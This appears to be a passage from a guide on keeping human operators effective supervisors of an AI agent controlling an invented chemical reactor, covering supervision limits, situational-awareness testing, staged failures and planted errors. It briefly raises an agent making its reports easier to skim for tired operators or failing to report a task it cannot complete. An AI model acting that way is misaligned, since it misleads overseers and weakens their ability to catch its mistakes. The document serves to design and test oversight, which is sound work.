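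Suppose the reactor earns €1,000 an hour, and 5 percent less while an operator controls the cooling by hand. Ten minutes of manual control then costs about €8. Doing this once in each of the year's 730 twelve-hour shifts would cost about €6,000, while doing it every hour would cost about €73,000. Four simulator days a year for ten operators, at €500 per operator per day, would add €20,000. These figures are invented, but a plant can estimate its own and subtract them from the agent's expected savings before buying the agent. If the plant instead counts the cost against each shift's production figures, supervisors have a reason to postpone practice.

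In a hospital, patients may be harmed when doctors practise without AI. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, doctors will miss a growth that AI would have helped them find in about eight of every hundred patients they examine this way. Studies of everyday use have found smaller gains or none, so the actual harm may be lower. Hospitals could also have doctors practise on recorded examinations, which puts no patient at risk.

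### How many agents one person can supervise

Companies often hope that agents will let one person do the work of several. A simple formula from research on teams of robots, where the result is known as fan-out, estimates how many agents that person can handle:

number of agents = (time an agent can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose each reactor agent can run for 12 minutes before it needs the operator, and each intervention takes 3 minutes. While the first agent runs alone, the operator has time for 12 ÷ 3 = 4 interventions with other agents. The operator can therefore handle five agents in total, returning to the first just as it needs attention again.

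The 3 minutes cover only the intervention itself. If the operator also takes 2 minutes to notice that an agent needs help and to recall what that reactor is doing, each intervention takes 5 minutes. The result is then 12 ÷ 5 + 1 = 3.4, so the operator can supervise three agents instead of five.

Even three is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the agents need the operator one at a time. Each agent needs the operator for 5 minutes out of every 17, or 29 percent of the time. If their problems arise independently, two or more agents will need the operator at once about 21 percent of the time. The true figure is higher, because an agent that has to wait needs help for longer.

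A shared failure, such as a loss of cooling water, lowers the limit further. If each reactor takes 5 minutes, the operator would start on the third only after the 10 minutes available in the earlier takeover example had run out.

The formula also sets aside no time for anything else. Three agents would occupy the operator for 15 minutes in every 17, or about 53 minutes an hour. The remaining 7 minutes would have to cover phone calls, permits and breaks, and would be too short for even one ten-minute period of manual control.

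A better agent makes this worse in one respect. If it could run alone for an hour, the formula would allow 13 agents, but the operator would deal with each reactor less often and would probably take longer to recall its condition. A manager who still used 5 minutes in the calculation would be cutting staff based on skills the operators were losing.

### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a similar reduction in staff, in which one pilot would fly a large airliner for part of the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of this arrangement, which it calls extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives the results of the study's interviews, large survey and two sets of simulator experiments.

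The second pilot does several jobs that are hard to replace, including checking the first pilot's decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and nobody noticed the mistake until the other pilot returned. Rutten and colleagues think an aircraft system could check some predictable tasks, but they found no replacement for cross-checking in general. More recent AI may be able to check more decisions, though an airline would have to demonstrate that.

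Another job is noticing when a colleague is ill. In one simulation study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect that their fellow pilot was incapacitated. The sensors that Rutten and colleagues considered were less reliable than a person, especially when a pilot was only partly incapacitated. Cabin crew could check the cockpit regularly, but might find a drowsy pilot too late.

The sleeping pilot is also a poor emergency reserve. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, a state called sleep inertia. The experimental procedure barred the returning pilot from making decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants found this hard to follow, and several called a fixed period unrealistic. Crews had difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest. They handled an engine fire as well as crews who had stayed together, but the returning pilot was already awake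 and in the cockpit when the fire began, and few crews took part.

Pilots flying alone reported boredom throughout, although their workload was comfortable. They also couldn't leave their seats during the planned two and a half hours, though healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet breaks.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that having one pilot at the controls is as safe as having two, which is weaker than finding it dangerous. The manufacturers had not shared details of some systems they planned to use, so the researchers couldn't assess them. EASA now wants proof that new cockpit technology helps in ordinary two-pilot flights before it reconsiders smaller crews.

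The US regulator has also moved towards larger crews for some small jets. It ended exemptions, from 29 September 2026, that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations designed for two (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). It cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the old rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The decision is only loosely relevant to airliners, because the proposal there is for one pilot to fly alone only during the cruise.

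A plant that hopes to go from two operators to one can follow EASA's sequence. It would first run the agent, and any system that monitors the operator's alertness, while both operators are still on shift. It would record the problems the second operator catches and remove the second position only if something else has been shown to catch them.

### Authority and incentives

Skilled, alert operators can still fail to intervene if intervening gets them into trouble. The reactor operator needs written authority to stop the agent without first asking a production manager. The rule against penalising unnecessary stops also matters, because even a sensible policy can produce many of them.

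Suppose a stop costs €5,000 in lost product and an overheated reactor costs €1 million. Even without counting injuries, a stop is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.5 percent. If the operator stops the agent each time the chance is just above that, about 199 stops in 200 will be unnecessary. A manager who judged the operator by those 199 stops would discourage decisions that the company should want.

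Output targets can discourage checking in less obvious ways. An operator who spends ten minutes comparing instruments before approving a feed increase produces less in that shift than one who approves it at once. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and rewarding good oversight. In the invented plant, managers could exclude time spent on checks, practice and following up justified suspicions from the production figures. They could also put someone outside production in charge of the practice schedule, so that practice continues in busy months.

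Good oversight is hard to reward. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measures of how people supervise can become a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to score well. A bonus for each check or stop would encourage this, because an operator could earn it without looking carefully at the reactor.

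## Testing whether operators are engaged, before and after launch

Operators can carry out checks and stops without paying attention, so the plant has to test whether they know what the agent is doing and notice when it goes wrong. It can start with design walkthroughs, then run simulator trials, and keep monitoring operators once the agent is running the reactor.

In a walkthrough, an operator looks at draft displays while a designer describes a situation, such as pressure starting to rise during a feed increase. The designer stops at each step and asks what the operator would look at, what the agent seems to be doing and what the operator would do next. If operators read "cooling optimised" as "more cooling", the wording is easiest to change at this stage. Kirwan's questions in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* suit walkthroughs because he tried them on early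 prototypes. But operators give a display their full attention while discussing it with its designer, so a walkthrough can't show what they would notice after five quiet hours.

The US nuclear regulator's research programme is a useful model for the simulator trials. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers ran three large experiments with novices and then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. A former operator on the research team played the crew's supervisor so that every participant had a similar experience. A chemical plant could use trainees to compare early versions of a display and save its own operators for the final trials, because it has few of them and can surprise each one only once.

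### Asking operators what they know

The best-tested measure of situational awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley devised. The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks the operator about the situation, then compares the answers with the true state of the process. For the invented reactor with its fouled sensor, the questions might include these:

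| Level | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | What is the cooling-water flow? | 2 kg/s |
| Understanding | Is the reactor hotter than its temperature sensor shows, cooler, or about the same? | About ten degrees hotter |
| Anticipating | If nobody intervenes, what will the pressure do in the next ten minutes? | Keep rising |

The question about the sensor could reveal the fault, so the experimenter also has to ask it at freezes when the sensor is accurate. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combines 14 earlier reviews, reports a concern that SAGAT's questions can change what people remember and consider relevant.

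The review recommends following the published procedure closely. Participants get three to five practice runs. The experimenter waits at least three minutes before the first freeze, then freezes the scenario at least two or three times, at random intervals of three to six minutes. Each freeze lasts at most two minutes and includes 10 to 15 questions. The experimenter scores the three levels separately, because an operator can know every reading without understanding what the readings mean together. Predictions need particular attention, because Sulistyawati, Wickens and Chui (2011), in *Prediction in Situation Awareness*, tested 16 fighter pilots with SAGAT and found them least accurate, and most overconfident, when predicting what would happen.

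The main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. Operators accept each question when they are ready, and the experimenter records how long they take to answer and whether they are right.

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) compared SAGAT and SPAM using 243 studies. SAGAT detected the expected difference in awareness in 94 percent of studies and SPAM in 64 percent, though the two predicted performance equally well. SPAM harmed performance or affected workload in 6 of 15 studies, while SAGAT did so in none of 11. Operators can also put off a SPAM question until they are less busy, which may hide the moments when they know least.

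The 94 percent figure slightly overstates how well SAGAT performs. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, it covers only the 64 studies that used the method as intended, and the figure for all 152 studies was 85.5 percent. Endsley was also evaluating her own method. All the evidence the 2026 review found for SAGAT's validity came from her reviews, although these cover studies by many other researchers.

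Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, found a more serious problem with the claim that awareness predicts performance. Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so, which gave r = 0.46. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers, the average was 0.29, so awareness scores would account for about 8 percent of the variation in performance instead of 21 percent. SAGAT is still the best choice in a simulator, but a good score can't replace a test of whether the operator catches a failure.

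Asking operators to rate their own awareness is much easier but much less informative. Another review by Endsley, published in 2020, found that most studies showed no significant correlation between a common self-rating questionnaire and SAGAT or SPAM scores. She attributes this to people reporting how confident and busy they feel. They may also rate their awareness higher when the task has gone well. An operator who doesn't know that the sensor is wrong has no reason to give a low rating. Confidence is still worth recording beside each SAGAT answer, because an operator who is wrong but certain is unlikely to check.

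The trials also need to include the phone calls and permits of a normal shift. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload increased in a task with unmanned vehicles. Measuring workload takes more than a questionnaire, because brain and heart recordings in the nuclear regulator's simulator studies detected some effects that participants' ratings missed.

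Operators' behaviour, such as which screens they open and where they look, is further evidence. But eye tracking captures only perception, the lowest level of awareness. In one review, ten studies compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four found a significant correlation.

### Staging a failure

The first time an operator sees an agent fail is the most informative part of a trial, because people become more careful afterwards. In a 2010 experiment reported in *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The students had practised finding faults without the aid, and the experimenters had warned them always to check its diagnosis. At the end of the session, the aid misdiagnosed a fault. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it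 fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail once at the start.

Pilots show a similar pattern. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) combined results from 35 flight-simulation studies. Pilots missed 50 percent of events outside the window when these were a complete surprise, for example on the last landing of a series without failures. They missed 23 percent when the events were less surprising, for example because a different system had already failed. If a plant staged five failures for each operator and averaged the results, it would mostly measure how operators perform when they expect trouble.

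The trial should therefore begin with a long period in which the agent works well, though it is uncertain how long this needs to be. In the spacecraft experiment, students who had received 20 correct diagnoses over two hours were no more likely to follow the wrong one than those who had received five in half an hour. No simulator session can resemble months of uneventful shifts, but a few hours would at least let the reactor's operators settle into their usual habits. They should know that the trials may include faults but not when the faults will occur, and some sessions should have none.

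The type of failure also matters. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), people used a decision aid that was perfectly reliable for several trials of a process-control task, then either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of their diagnoses much more than losing the aid did. A plant that tested only agent shutdowns would therefore overestimate how well its operators handle agent failures.

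The first failure most operators face in testing should be wrong advice that no alarm would catch, because that is when the plant depends on them most. In the invented plant, the agent might misread a maintenance note and propose increasing the feed while one of the two cooling pumps is out of service. The pump's status is shown on another screen. Later sessions can include a fouled sensor and a sudden shutdown.

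The experimenter should stop the simulation as soon as the operator accepts or rejects the proposal, and ask what the operator saw. Reichenbach and colleagues did this with the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not checked everything they needed to. The other five had opened every relevant reading, but four of them seemed not to have properly taken in what they saw, which a log of opened screens would not have shown.

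SAGAT's repeated freezes belong in a different session from the surprise failure, because frequent questions could restore operators' attention, as the telephone call did for Mackworth's participants. An operator who is asked about cooling flow also learns to watch it. Running the surprise failure first may slightly inflate the later awareness scores, because operators will be more suspicious of the agent.

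### What 30 successes prove

Suppose 30 operators each face one surprise failure and all of them catch it. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

Operators who catch thirty failures in a row could still have a miss rate of almost one in ten. For longer runs without a miss, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

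| Trials without a miss | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The invented plant has only ten operators, so even if all of them caught the failure, a true miss rate of 26 percent would still be plausible. Testing each operator three times wouldn't solve this, because only the first failure would surprise them, and repeated results from one person aren't independent. The plant could borrow operators from similar plants or recruit former ones, as the nuclear regulator did, but hardly any plant could find 299.

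For rare, severe events, this limits how much protection the plant can attribute to its operators. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous proposal once every two years, and 30 trials have shown that operators miss no more than 10 percent of such proposals. The plant then can't rule out one missed proposal every 20 years, which is far too often if the result could be an explosion. If the automatic trip fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the operators, the two together fail once in 20,000 years, and the trip provides most of that protection. Engineers can also test the trip far more often than they can test operators, who become more careful after the first test.

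The 10 percent is itself optimistic, since operators in a simulator know that someone is watching them and that nothing can explode.

### Deciding whether the system passes

The plant should set its acceptance thresholds before the trials, or the team may be tempted to choose ones that its design has already met. The thresholds below are illustrative and assume that the plant has found 30 operators.

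| What the trial measures | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|
| **Routine performance** | |
| Time the reactor spends within its temperature limits | At least as long as when operators run it alone |
| Answers to SAGAT questions | At least 80 percent right at each level, and no worse than with a less automated design |
| Unnecessary stops | No more than 3 in 30 sessions without a fault |
| **Failure performance** | |
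| The agent proposes more feed with a cooling pump out of service | At least 29 of 30 operators refuse |
| The agent shuts down without warning | All 30 operators have the temperature under control before the trip would act |
| Nobody responds to a failure | The trip makes the reactor safe every time |

The design has to pass every row because, if the plant combined the rows into one score, excellent routine performance could offset operators' following dangerous advice. There is a limit on unnecessary stops because an operator who stopped the agent in every session would catch every failure.

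With only 30 operators, a trial that requires at least 29 to reject the dangerous proposal can still pass a bad design or fail a good one. If one operator in five would accept the proposal, the design has only about a 1 percent chance of passing. But if only one in 20 would accept it, the design still fails almost half the time. A plant that allowed more misses would reject fewer good designs but accept more bad ones. Even a design that passes with a single miss could have a true miss rate of 15 percent.

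### Signs of decline in service

Simulator trials can't show how a year of working with the agent affects people's attention, so the plant has to keep measuring after launch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several warning signs to look for in records of how people review an agent's work. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or people may spend no longer on complicated plans than on simple ones. They may also disagree with the agent less often over time, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

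For example, the reactor operators might spend 90 seconds on each feed-increase plan in January and 15 seconds in June, while approving 98 percent of plans in both months. The shorter reviews are ambiguous, because operators may have learned to read the display faster. A drop in how often they opened the pressure history before approving the ten largest increases, from eight times in January to two in June, would be more worrying. Mitchell and colleagues propose this last kind of measure but report no test of it, so a plant should treat such a drop as a reason to investigate, not as proof of inattention.

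Nobody can freeze a running reactor to ask SAGAT questions, but during an ordinary phone call a supervisor can ask the operator one or two, such as how much cooling water the agent is using. This method shares SPAM's weaknesses, because the operator can look up the answer before replying.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the agent. Reviewers can check whether its reports become more confident or easier to skim when operators seem tired. Engineers can give it a task it can't complete, such as reading a disconnected gauge, and check whether it reports the failure.

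### Planted errors

A more direct test is to plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether operators catch them. Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way. The screening system inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately reveals whether the item was inserted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the inserted image.

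The practice is also meant to help screeners notice threats by making them less rare. According to *Covert Testing*, an archived page from the US Transportation Security Administration, the agency has tens of thousands of these images and uses the results to tailor training. It also tests its officers with inert bombs.

The best evidence that such tests are valid comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million false images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the false images were also more likely to catch testers who tried to smuggle real prohibited items through, even though screeners in an earlier study had considered about a third of such images unrealistic.

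However, it took about 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 percent of the variation in screeners' scores reflected real differences between them. Buser and colleagues cite recommendations of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. A standard formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

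new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images and reaching 0.9 nearly 390. A reactor operator who met one planted error a month would take 14 years to reach 170. The exact number would differ in a chemical plant, but planted errors clearly can't rank individual operators fairly there.

Planted errors can still show how well the system as a whole is working. Ten operators would together meet 120 of them a year. If they caught about 80 percent, the estimate of the true rate would be accurate to within roughly 7 percentage points, or somewhat less accurate because the same people are tested repeatedly.

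A planted error must never be able to affect the reactor. Engineers could, for example, add a step that exceeds the feed limit to a written plan, and have separate software block the plan even if the operator approves it. They shouldn't falsify the pressure gauge or the heat balance, because operators need some displays they can always believe.

### Surveillance, gaming and false alarms

A company may record how long operators look at each screen in order to improve safety, and later use the records to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners according to how many fake threat images they find. Operators who expect their records to be used this way have good reason to resist the whole monitoring programme, and they may also stop admitting when they are tired or confused.

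Each operator sees only a small number of planted errors, which is a strong reason not to use the results for pay or discipline. The plant should agree in writing with its operators what it will record, who can see it and when it will delete it. Managers should see only group results, while individual results go to the operator and a trainer. These limits don't fully answer the objection, because the trainer can't ignore an operator who repeatedly misses dangerous errors. The trainer can arrange practice and then a proper simulator test, which is a sounder basis for deciding whether someone is fit to supervise the reactor.

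Operators can also game the measures, for example by leaving a plan open for 90 seconds without reading it, or by warning each other about this month's planted error. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10 percent of its false images every year. A plant could base its planted errors on mistakes the agent has really made, vary them between operators, and have people who don't work shifts write them. It should also avoid setting targets for review time.

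The hardest objection to answer is that planted errors add false alarms to critical work. With 120 planted errors a year and one real error every two years, operators would see 240 planted errors for every real one. An operator who noticed something wrong could reasonably assume it was another test. Operators must therefore follow the same rule as airport screeners, who have to report what they see before the system shows them whether it was real. The plant should also never introduce test errors during start-up, an alarm or a takeover, and software should withdraw any that are active when a real problem begins. If operators still start to delay their response to real faults, the plant should move the tests from live work to the simulator.

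### When to redesign the system or reduce its autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. A break is easy to give after a single miss, but one miss is weak evidence of a lasting problem, since an operator who normally catches 80 percent of planted errors still misses one in five. When many operators make the same mistake, the design is a more likely cause than any individual operator, and the reason for the mistake suggests what to change in the design.

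| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Most operators don't look at the reading that would reveal the fault. | Move it next to the agent's proposal, or add an alarm. |
| Operators look at the reading but can't say what it showed. | Simplify the display and give operators more of the work that uses that reading. |
| Operators notice the contradiction but believe the agent. | Have the agent present evidence without a recommendation, and train operators on its past mistakes. |
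| The slowest operators act too late, even with a good alarm. | Stop counting the operator as a safeguard against that hazard, and automate the response or slow the hazard. |
| Operators miss more errors after the supplier updates the agent. | Return to the earlier version until the new one has passed the trials. |

The plant should reduce the agent's autonomy immediately if the trip or an alarm catches a dangerous action that the operator had approved or overlooked, or if a redesigned system fails the same trial again. It should do this by narrowing the range in which the agent can adjust the cooling, or by giving the task back to the operators. It shouldn't make the agent ask for permission more often, because the operators have just shown that they don't catch its mistakes reliably. Before restoring the agent's autonomy, the plant should repeat the trials with a fault that the operators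 haven't met.
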